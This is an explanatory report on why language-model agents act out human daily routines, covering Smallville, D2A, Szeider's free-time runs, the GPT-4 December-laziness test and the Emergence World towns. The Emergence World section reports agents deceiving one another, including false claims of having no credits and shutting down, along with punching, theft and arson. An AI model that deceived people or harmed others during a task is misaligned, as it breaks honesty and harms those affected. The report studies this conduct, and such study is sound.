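# Why language-model agents behave as if they had human daily routines

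## What counts as a routine, and why its cause is hard to establish

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with memory, tools and repeated turns to act. Many agents behave as if they had a human day, although they have no body and do not live through days. They plan their mornings, stop for lunch, keep journals, review their work and give reasons for what they do. The usual explanation, which this report calls the corpus explanation, is that language models learn from enormous collections of text full of people describing their lives, and that these patterns carry over into the agents' behavior. This explanation is plausible, but people assert it far more often than they test it.

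Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents for ten cycles with instructions that included "You have no external task and can do what you want". One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, began by writing down the objective of building a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its topic. By the fifth cycle it had pseudocode for a route-finding algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid. It worked through the mathematics on a toy case, planned a three-cycle experiment and wrote the script for it. In the tenth cycle it reviewed the script and listed four bugs to fix.

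A routine is a recurring, ordered pattern of activities, so a single run cannot establish one. Szeider ran six models three times each. In every run, o3 and GPT-5 carried out a project of this sort, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical inquiry into its own nature. xAI's Grok 4 carried out a project in one run, experimented on itself in another and turned to philosophy in another. Three runs per model is a small sample, but it suggests that some models have a consistent way of filling free time and others do not. Szeider thinks the patterns "likely" reflect training data and architectural biases, but none of the runs tests that explanation.

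### What acts on an output, in order

Every agent is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, they adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting a vast body of text, the training corpus. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention books, news articles, code and forum conversations, and point out that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires some model of the people in it. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent by training it further on dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining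 one character, or persona, out of the many that a pretrained model can simulate.

The next part is the agent program, the ordinary code around the model. It stores memories, requests plans, carries out actions and starts the next turn. Engineers often call it a harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a model plus a harness. The prompt is the text that the program passes to the model at run time. It contains instructions, any description of a character, retrieved memories and often the current date. The model produces an output only after it receives the prompt.

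The ant-colony project looks less spontaneous when seen in this order. Szeider's program fed each cycle's output into the next through a template for reflection and planning. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and its closing text in each cycle as a private note to itself. So the program and prompt had set up the diary, the review and the plan before o3 wrote anything. The ants came from the model, and so did the difference between o3's projects and Opus's philosophy, since all six models ran under the same program and prompt (though with different settings for randomness and reply length).

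### Timetables, motives and plans

Someone who calls an agent's day human-like may mean the agent's timetable, its stated motives, or its planning. An agent can resemble a human in one of these respects without resembling one in the others.

The timetable covers meals, sleep and working hours. The agents of AI Village, a public project in which several models pursue long-range goals on their own computers, work weekdays from 9am to 5pm Pacific time, office hours that the operators chose. When the operators wrote AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the hours were 10am to 2pm, and they hoped to give the agents "an 8 hour work day" eventually. The simulated townspeople of Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment, had a fuller timetable that included breakfast and bedtime. How well such timetables match real ones depends heavily on the data the agents receive. In *Empirical Grounding Improves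 the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), agents without data on how people spend their time produced daily profiles that correlated with real ones at 0.528. With time-use and demographic data, the correlation was 0.912.

Stated motives are sentences such as "I need a break". In Szeider's experiment, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would open its next cycle by messaging the operator. It reread its notes instead, and explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Sentences like these describe a cause, but the description may be false, so a stated motive is itself behaviour that needs explaining. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice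 questions about how they typically handle everyday tasks, then compared the answers with what the models did. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice.

Planning means setting goals, acting and reviewing, as the ant-colony agent did. Of the human-like behaviours, it depends least on human examples. Breaking a long job into steps and checking the results helps with any long job, so a model that developers reward for finishing such jobs could learn to plan without copying people. An agent has no use for lunch, so an unrequested lunch break is better evidence of an origin in human writing than a to-do list is, provided the prompt didn't mention lunch or a person who eats it.

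In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology to describe a human habit as an action that a familiar cue triggers directly, without any weighing of outcomes. Stress, depletion and mental load make people more likely to act on habit, and people differ in which habits they have and how strong these are. A tired person, for example, may reach for coffee on walking into the kitchen. Bao and colleagues observe that most human-like agents choose actions only by the results they expect. To give their own agents habits, they had to build in a collection of 571 cue-and-action pairs and assign a selection to each simulated character. An agent that eats at noon because its schedule lists a meal then is carrying out a plan, and nothing resembling hunger has built up beforehand.

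### Four candidate causes

Suppose an agent writes at noon that it is stopping for lunch. The cause may be the agent program, if it requests an hour-by-hour schedule every simulated morning, or the prompt, if it describes the agent as a shopkeeper with two children. It may be the pretraining text, since lunch follows a morning's work in many diaries and novels. Post-training could also be the cause, if developers rewarded replies in a warm, personal voice or trained the model on examples that contained such pauses. Any of these can produce the same sentence, and they can also act together.

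In the spring of 2026, the chatbot Claude kept telling users to go to bed, in one case at half past eight in the morning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected explanations in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, pointed to the training data, which includes many books on the human need for sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested either a hidden prompt or a conversation close to the limit of text the model can take in at once, which might favour a closing phrase. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour a "character tic" and hoped to fix it in later models. All of these explanations fit Claude's output, but nobody offered a test of them.

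Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the general point with a puzzle from psychology in which a character does not know that someone has moved his chocolate. A model may answer correctly because it tracks what the character believes, or because the puzzle and its answer were in the training text. To find out which, researchers have to examine what information the network encodes and whether it uses that information. They mostly lack such evidence for agents, as distinct from language models on their own.

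Researchers can rule out some causes by holding them constant. Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a shared prompt and the same four tools, and recorded 23 aspects of how each one worked, such as when it asks questions and whether it states its assumptions. The profiles were stable enough that one built from a tenth of the tasks identified the right model 80% of the time. Because the models shared the same program and prompt, the differences between them must come from the models themselves. The comparison does not show how much of these differences comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

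The team also tried to change the models' behaviour. Instructing Google's Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviours raised their average frequency from 3.6% to 23.0%, but the effect was very uneven. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. Training a smaller Gemma on transcripts from Claude Opus 5 hardly moved it towards Opus (similarity was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 after, depending on the method). This training was brief compared with a developer's full post-training, so its small effect is weak evidence that the behaviours come from pretraining rather than post-training.

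Outsiders often cannot tell whether the system they are studying has changed. In early 2026 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate changes that affected Claude Code, its coding agent, and two related products. Developers who used the model directly through its programming interface (API) were unaffected. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 was asked every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. On six days in September it answered August 2026 instead of the usual January, and on those days its comments on political questions were longer, averaging 82.5 characters against 71.0. Presumably something behind the service had changed, but an outsider could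 not tell whether it was the model or a hidden prompt.

Reading the training text to find the cause of a routine is impractical, because developers of leading models mostly keep the text private and it is too long to read. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word pieces, which would take one person roughly 250,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. Searching the text is faster, but a search for lunch breaks returns far too many passages, and finding them doesn't establish whether they caused a particular output.

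Even someone with the corpus, the architecture and the training code could not work out a model's behaviour without training it. Training starts from random numbers and makes an enormous series of small adjustments, and no theory predicts the result. OpenAI said in December 2023, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that separate training runs "even using the same datasets" can produce models with noticeably different personalities and writing styles. A finished model is also hard to predict. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models under fully repeatable conditions, changing only the date in the prompt. Moving the date by one day switched the answers to a median of 4.3% of test items between right and wrong, on tasks where the date is irrelevant.

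### The winter break of 2023

An older dispute, about a chatbot, also involved a date in the prompt. In late 2023 users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, simplifying its answers or leaving the work to them. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and was doing the same because ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the current date.

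Part of this is easy to test, because anyone who uses the model through the API can set the date. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal-data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 954 times, with instructions that gave the month as May in half the runs and December in the other half. According to Lynch's figures, quoted in Willison (2023), the May answers averaged 4298 characters and the December answers 4086, a difference of about 5%. If the month made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ (the p-value from a t-test).

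Reports conflict on whether the result was reproduced. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, others independently reproduced it. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondhand summary that does not name the replicator, reports a failed attempt with 80 answers per month and p ≈ 0.089, above the customary threshold of 0.05. That failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lynch's figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, and a comparison with 80 answers per month would detect a gap of that size only slightly more than half the time.

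Even if the gap was real, it would show that the month in the prompt changed the length of the answers, but not that human slackness was the reason. Lynch compared only two months, so the test could not show whether December differed from October or March, and it did not examine the training text. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Databricks, told CIO Dive that the December text in the corpus might have been less detailed, but that the whole difference might also be chance.

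Later work makes it look more likely that the date affects answers without following a seasonal pattern. In Zahran and colleagues' six models, swapping one plausible date for another changed the length of an answer by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. (These are shifts in single answers, which partly cancel in a group average, so they are not directly comparable with Lynch's 5%.) *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with the dates of 2024 and measured accuracy instead of length. On multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02, and a given date moved two models in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is some evidence against the winter-break idea, because models from different companies learn from heavily overlapping text, and a December slump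 in that text should move them in the same direction. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo.

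## What the agent's program and instructions contribute

The programs behind the best-known human-like agents give the model a date, along with a name, a job, a family, a bedtime and a request for a schedule. Much of the resulting day therefore comes from the people who wrote the program. Some designers specified nearly everything and others very little, so comparing their agents gives a rough idea of what the model adds.

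### A day in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The program gave each character a description, a memory, periodic reflection and a plan. The model is long outdated, but later agent programs still use versions of these parts.

Each character starts as one paragraph of text. According to John Lin's paragraph, he keeps a pharmacy, "loves to help people" and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores the pieces as John's first memories. A character's file can also contain a timetable. A tutorial on language-model agents, also titled *Generative Agents*, reproduces the file of Isabella Rodriguez, who owns the café. Under "lifestyle", it has her going to bed around 11 pm and waking up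 around 6 am. If Isabella gets up at six, the model is following an instruction, so her early start isn't evidence about the training corpus.

As the day goes on, the program adds a line of text to the character's memory for each thing the character does or sees nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream. It soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores every memory against the current situation:

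score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory, which gives about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program stores the memory. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them, with every weight α set to 1. The program puts as many of the highest-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit. A trivial event from a minute ago can therefore score lower than yesterday's break-up, if the break-up's higher importance more than makes up for its lower recency.

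The prompt that asks the model to rate an event's importance gives brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of purely mundane events, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of extremely poignant ones. So the designers put a human idea of what matters in life into the instructions, and the model extended it to new cases, rating cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

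The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. It sends the model the character's 100 latest memories and asks for three questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks for five insights and the memories that support them. One insight was that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores the insights as new memories, so later reflections can build on them. Klaus seems to someone watching to pause and take stock of his life because the program starts a reflection whenever the total passes the threshold.

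The program has the model write the plan in stages. For Eddy Lin, it first sends a summary of his character and of the day before, including that he finished his morning routine at 7 am and got ready to sleep around 10 pm. The prompt ends partway through a numbered list headed "Eddy's plan today in broad strokes", and the model continues the list. In the published example, Eddy gets up at 8, goes to classes at 10, composes from 1 to 5, eats dinner at 5:30 and goes to bed by 11. The program then has the model divide these blocks into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The hourly plan includes a quick break at 4 pm to "recharge his creative energy". The most detailed plan turns that break into a snack of fruit, a granola bar or nuts, followed by a short walk at 4:05.

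Park and colleagues added the finer stages of planning because they thought it unrealistic for a painter to plan four hours of painting without stopping to mix paint, rest or clean up. By their description, though, these stages only prompt the model for more detail, so the idea of Eddy eating a granola bar came from the model.

At each time step, the program shows the model what the character has just seen and prompts it to choose between continuing the plan and reacting. If the character reacts, the program has the model rewrite the rest of the plan. An action that never gets into a plan rarely happens. For example, twelve characters heard about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, but only five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments when asked, while four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day.

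### Klaus's three lunches

Park and colleagues illustrate the need for planning with an agent named Klaus. They describe prompting the model with Klaus's background and the time of day, and asking what he should do at that moment. Klaus then has lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. With the planning step, he has lunch at the café at noon while reading, works on his paper in the library at 1:00 and takes a walk in the park at 3:00.

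Without a plan, the model still links midday with lunch, but the first lunch has no effect on the second. Park and colleagues describe a prompt containing Klaus's background and the time, and they don't mention his earlier meals. If the prompt left them out, each of the three answers was sensible in itself, because the model had no information that Klaus had eaten. The model supplied a suitable activity, but a routine also needs an order, which here came from the program.

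This is one illustration, not a counted trial, but a later experiment with a different model produced a similar case. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed a character called Alice in a simulated house and had several agent programs choose her activity for each 20-minute period. One was ReAct, a simple design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In the example they print, Alice prepares food in seven of the eight periods between 8:00 and 10:40 a.m., making scrambled eggs with spinach twice. In another run, seven of her twelve activities were baths.

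Missing information is a less certain explanation for the repetition here. In their general description of the experiment, Wang and colleagues say that every agent chooses its next activity in light of its past ones. The ReAct prompt they print contains only the background, the time and instructions, although the background may have included earlier events. If the prompt did include the agent's earlier breakfasts, the model failed to use that information, and the program would have to do more than keep a record to prevent the repetition.

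The Smallville characters' mistakes are better evidence of what the model contributes than their successes. Some characters walked into the college dormitory's one-person bathroom while another was using it. Park and colleagues say this happened because real dormitory bathrooms usually serve several people at once. Another character, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". Nothing in the program would lead to either mistake, so both presumably come from what the model learned in training. The mistakes involve general knowledge rather than routines, but they show that such knowledge can override the facts of the simulated town.

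### What a hundred judges preferred

To measure what each part of the program adds, Park and colleagues ran the town for two simulated days and then interviewed the characters. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked characters to describe their typical weekday schedule and to say what they would be doing at 10 am the next day.

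Four versions of the program answered the questions: the full one and three with parts of the memory stream switched off. For comparison, the team hired a different crowdworker for each character to watch a replay of the character's two days and write answers in its voice. Then 100 judges each watched a replay of one character and ranked the five sets of answers by believability, using one question from each group. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

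| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) except the one between the last two rows. Access to observations raised the score by 4.43 points, adding plans raised it by another 1.24, and adding reflections by another 3.01. With TrueSkill's default settings, a lead of 1.24 points means winning about 58% of direct comparisons, and the full program would beat the most reduced version about 93% of the time.

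Plans made the smallest difference, which is surprising given Klaus's three lunches. The study's design probably explains this. All four versions answered from memories of the same two days, which the full program had produced using its planning step. A version without access to plans could therefore still remember a day with one lunch. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have drifted apart and been hard to compare, and they expect it to understate the differences. The study therefore measures how the parts of the program affect a character's answers about its life, not how the character would have lived without them.

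The judges also ranked the answers of human crowdworkers fourth out of five. Park and colleagues point out that crowdworkers are not the best possible human comparison, since a skilled writer would presumably have done better. Even so, a higher believability ranking doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is more like a person's.

### Writing in the motives

Characters in Smallville don't get hungry; they eat because their plans list meals, and the plans list meals because the model predicts that people eat. Wang and colleagues tried to give their own agent, D2A (Desire-driven Autonomous Agent), a reason to eat by writing one into its program.

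D2A keeps eleven numbers for Alice, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Six cover bodily states, such as hunger, thirst and sleepiness, and the rest include safety, social connection, joy and spiritual satisfaction. Alice's personality sets a target for most of them. Her target for social connection, for example, is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. Personality also sets how fast the numbers get worse. In each 20-minute step, an extremely sociable Alice has a two-in-three chance of losing a point of social connection, and a slightly sociable one has a one-in-six chance.

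At each step the program has the model put the numbers into words, because language models often handle bare numbers badly. A social connection score of 0 might become "completely isolated". The model then proposes three activities, predicts how Alice would feel after each one and picks the best. A second part of the simulation, the Game Master, reports what happened, and the model updates the numbers to match.

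In one run, Alice began hungry, thirsty, dirty and short of company. The model chose to have her make breakfast rather than shower or meditate for a few minutes. Alice then went to the bathroom and showered, and later tried to phone family or friends. These activities resemble an ordinary morning, but each one addressed a need whose level the program had set as a number. The model had to supply only a way to meet each need, such as breakfast for hunger.

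Wang and colleagues compared D2A with ReAct and two other agents: BabyAGI, which works through a list of tasks in order of priority, and LLMob, which derives motives from the character's profile. All four ran on Llama 3.1 70B, 15 times each. A model rewrote the resulting activity lists in a uniform style, and GPT-4o then judged which of two lists seemed more human, making 100 comparisons for each pair of agents. It chose D2A's lists more often than those of each other agent. The team also showed 19 pairs of lists to human judges, with eight judges per pair. GPT-4o's choice matched the majority's on all 11 pairs where more than three quarters of the judges agreed, and on four of the five with a smaller majority.

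The desires probably contributed to the result, but other differences may have too. D2A's prompt includes an instruction to keep actions "reasonable and varied". ReAct's prompt has no such instruction, and Alice's mornings under ReAct looked strange because they were repetitive. D2A also weighs three options before each action, while ReAct produces one. A fairer test would add the instruction about variety to the other prompts or remove it from D2A's.

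As a second measure, Wang and colleagues added up how far each of Alice's numbers fell short of its target and called the total dissatisfaction. D2A reduced it much more than the other agents did when the numbers started at random values, but the comparison was uneven because D2A was the only agent that could see the numbers. Its lead was small when every number started at 5. Three people who planned twelve steps of Alice's morning reduced dissatisfaction more than any of the agents did. Wang and colleagues write in their account of this trial that these people had read only the description of the house, but elsewhere they write that the human player received the same desire values as D2A. If the three people did work without the numbers, their success suggests that the eleven scales partly reflect what people do in the morning.

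Adding a plan to D2A made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent kept following its hourly schedule after its needs had changed. The difference may be due to chance, because running the 42 steps took so long that they report no measure of how much the results varied. Planning was essential for Klaus because his program had no other way to register that lunch was over, whereas in D2A a meal changes the hunger score. Klaus's schedule and D2A's hunger score both serve to stop an agent from eating lunch three times, and the designers provided both.

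D2A beat the other agents, but its behavior is still not very human. In the sample output that Wang and colleagues print, Alice drinks water and rests, meditates, drinks more water, has a snack, takes a nap at 9:20, lies down again, meditates and prepares another snack. In a morning written by a person, she brushes her teeth, showers, has breakfast, watches videos, phones friends, exercises and sits down to work. D2A's version is more like a sick day at home than a weekday because the agent responds to each need as it arises.

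### Taking the character away

Smallville and D2A both start from a description of a human being, so their designers were asking for a human-like day. The prompt for Szeider's agents had no such description and gave them no name, age, job or home. Across the 18 runs, seven agents carried out projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven developed theories about their own nature.

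| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories of its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the runs that Szeider describes includes a meal, a bedtime or a day off. This is some evidence that meals and bedtimes depend on a human character or a simulated home, but it is weak because the agents had little opportunity to eat or sleep. They could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, and the prompt divided their time into cycles rather than days. Testing whether an agent without a character takes lunch breaks would require at least giving it a clock.

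That leaves the plans and notes, which the program's template prompted the agents to write, as in the ant-colony project. Szeider nevertheless describes the loops of reflection and planning as a "spontaneous emergence" common to all the agents. Supporting that description would require running the same models without the template, but Szeider did not vary the program.

Feelings and intellectual interests are harder to attribute to the program. The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own behaviour reported a "sense of accomplishment" after its first cycles. One Opus agent took up the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, then moved on to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, chaos theory and a mathematical theory of consciousness. The prompt mentions none of these, and the agents had no tool for looking things up, so what Opus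 wrote about Gödel must have come mostly from its training. That knowledge doesn't explain why it chose Gödel over ants, since every model in the experiment had learned about both.

The operator only replied to messages and kept the replies short, but some replies may have strongly influenced the agents' choice of topics. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that the experiment was about "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to explore. It then chose emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent asked about the rules of its exchange with the operator, who answered that the game could not be infinite "since I'm mortal". The agent then wrote about how limited time gives life meaning.

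How often the agents wrote to the operator also varied with the model. Sonnet sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Opus 7.7 and Gemini 5.3, while GPT-5 sent 2.3 and o3 sent 0.7. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini were also the three models that never started a project. Perhaps agents preoccupied with their own nature have more to ask, but the conversations may also have drawn them further into the subject. The experiment cannot separate these two possibilities.

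None of the 18 agents asked for more abilities, tried to continue past the end of its session or complained about existing in separate cycles. Intelligent machines in fiction often do these things, so one might expect at least one agent to do them if agents simply acted out whatever their training text contained. Post-training may have suppressed this behavior, or ten cycles may have been too few for it to appear.

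In an ethics statement, Szeider favours training on human-written text over genuine self-awareness as an explanation of the agents' behaviour. Training is the more reasonable explanation of the two, but it does little to explain why o3 and Opus behaved so differently, since both learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of the model from that of its circumstances. After the tenth cycle, Szeider had each of the six models take over every agent's history and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). The ratings varied with the model, since on o3's histories o3 gave an average of 1.0 and Sonnet gave 6.7. They also varied with the history. o3's rating rose to 5.3 when it took over Sonnet's histories, and Grok's rose from 1.0 on its own histories to 9.3 on Sonnet's. An agent's reports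 about itself therefore depend on both the model and the text already in its context, and in most agents the program determines how much of that text to keep.

### Changing only the model

Szeider gave the agents very little, whereas Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a detailed simulated town for theirs in *Emergence World*. It had more than 40 locations, New York's time and weather, and more than 120 tools (actions an agent can call on). Ten agents lived there for 15 days, each with a fixed role such as explorer, scientist or conflict mediator. To compare models, the team ran five copies of the town with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of the four.

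The prompt tells the agents that they are AI agents, not people, but it also gives them much of the structure of a human life. Each agent has four needs, measured from 0 to 100: energy, knowledge, influence and self-care. Energy falls constantly and the agent dies if it reaches zero, so recharging takes the place of meals. An agent recharges at home and pays in credits, which it can earn by presenting its achievements to the others and winning their votes. The prompt also recommends keeping a diary and setting up daily routines, and requires the agent to end each turn by stating its mood in two or three words, such as "quietly content". An agent in this town that goes home, looks after itself and writes in its diary is doing what the prompt suggests.

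The outcomes were still very different. The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with crime counts from Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The deceptions are those the team could confirm from the town's records.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
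|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures in their first day, including a tax on inaction, and cast 98% of their votes over the whole run in favour. In most of their confirmed deceptions, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, while the records showed that it still had some. The count excludes 11 false statements that Claude agents made as part of declared experiments. The Grok agents were punching each other within hours, and all of them were dead after about four days.

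Writing a need into an agent's prompt does not guarantee a routine that meets it. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days. Their prompt listed the same needs as the other agents' prompts and warned in capital letters that they would die without energy. The Claude and Gemini agents had the same instructions, and all of them kept themselves supplied for 15 days. The difference between these towns came from the model, either because some models are better at managing credits and using the tools or because they have a stronger tendency to look after themselves.

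The crime figures also depend on the prompt. The prompt describes violence as criminal but lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore one's influence. The conflict mediator's instructions include "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's include "take what you can". The models responded differently to the same mixture of temptations and prohibitions. With other instructions, the order of the towns might change.

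An agent's neighbours also affect its behaviour. Kade, whose role was risk researcher, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, where Kade also ran on Claude, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice, which were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there. Grok agents committed fewer violations in the mixed town, in 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that calmer neighbours restrained them. The roles may also have contributed, because Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one.

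Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. Each row of the table describes one run, chosen as representative. The team ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern held, but doesn't publish how much the results varied. The two accounts of the mixed town also differ. The company's summary lists 352 crimes, while the breakdown by agent in the paper adds up to 237. All four models were cheaper versions, not their developers' strongest. Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models from this evidence.

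The towns began with identical instructions, so most of the large differences between them can reasonably be attributed to the models, with some allowance for chance. But swapping models cannot show whether pretraining or post-training made the Grok agents violent, a limit that also applies to Song and colleagues' comparison of 18 models. The comparison between towns is also most reliable at the start. Within a day, each town had its own history of votes or fistfights, which entered the agents' memories and then their prompts. By the second week, agents in different towns faced different circumstances, and an early difference between two models could have grown into a much larger one.

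Swapping the model is even less useful for explaining what the towns had in common. Agents in all five towns wrote public posts, from 12 in the GPT-5-mini town to 360 in the mixed one. The prompt told every agent that blogs and notices would restore its influence, and every model had learned from text in which people write such things. Either the prompt or the training could produce the posts, and both are still present when the model is changed.

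## How descriptions of daily life become a learned sequence of actions

When the Smallville program prompted the model to break Eddy Lin's afternoon into small steps, the model generated a plan that included a granola bar and a short walk. If such details come from the training corpus, then learning to predict the next word must somehow teach a model what people do and in what order.

### What follows noon

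During pretraining, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and computes an error, called the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and p is the probability the network gave to the actual word wₜ, given all the words before it. (Real models use word pieces.) A word adds nothing to the loss L when p is 1, and adds more as p gets closer to 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower L.

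Suppose that the words "at noon she" occur 20 times in an invented corpus, with these continuations:

| Next word | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ate | 10 | 0.50 |
| left | 5 | 0.25 |
| phoned | 3 | 0.15 |
| slept | 2 | 0.10 |

A model that gives each of the four words the same probability has an average loss of 1.39 on these words, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "ate" 97% and each of the others 1% has a higher loss, 2.32, because half the time the correct word is one it gave only 1%. The lowest possible loss is 1.21, and a model reaches it only when its probabilities equal the shares in the table. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the word frequencies in its text.

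Suppose an agent program sends the model the words "At noon she", takes the most likely next word and looks it up in a list of actions, where "ate" means going to the kitchen and having lunch. The agent then has lunch every day, although the woman in the corpus eats in only half of the sentences. If the program instead picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities, the agent has lunch on about half of the days. Some of an agent's regularity can therefore come from how the program chooses among the model's predictions.

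The model learns order in the same way, because each prediction depends on all the words before it. Few writers would continue "at noon she ate, and at half past twelve she" with another "ate", so the model is less likely to predict a second lunch after a first. The first lunch has this effect only if it is in the prompt, and its absence may be why Klaus ate lunch three times.

A neural network can predict what follows "at noon the lighthouse keeper" even if that phrase never occurs in the corpus, whereas a table of counts cannot. The network uses the same adjustable numbers for every sentence, so what it learns from sentences about nurses and shopkeepers also affects its predictions about lighthouse keepers.

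### Scripts

In the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Schank proposed in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that people understand stories with the help of scripts, which describe "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". He developed the idea with the psychologist Robert Abelson in *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977). In their best-known example, the restaurant script, a hungry customer with money enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves, with less money and no longer hungry. Someone who reads that John ordered lasagna and later paid can use the script to infer that he ate it.

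Schank distinguished scripts from plans with the example of a hungry bear. A bear that has always lived in the same forest follows a script and goes to its usual bees' nest. A bear in a new forest has to plan how to find food, reach it and take it.

In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked Stanford students to list about 20 things that people do in a familiar situation, to find out whether people share scripts. The 35 students who described getting up and leaving for school mentioned 770 actions in total, and all but 26 of these were mentioned by more than one student. They most often listed getting up, dressing, eating breakfast, brushing teeth and leaving the house.

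What people wrote depended on the instructions, though. When Bower and colleagues asked for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures. Even in the lists, people wrote that someone ate soup without mentioning that he dipped a spoon into it and raised it to his lips. Most training text resembles the stories more than the lists, and it covers daily life unevenly because writers leave out what readers already know.

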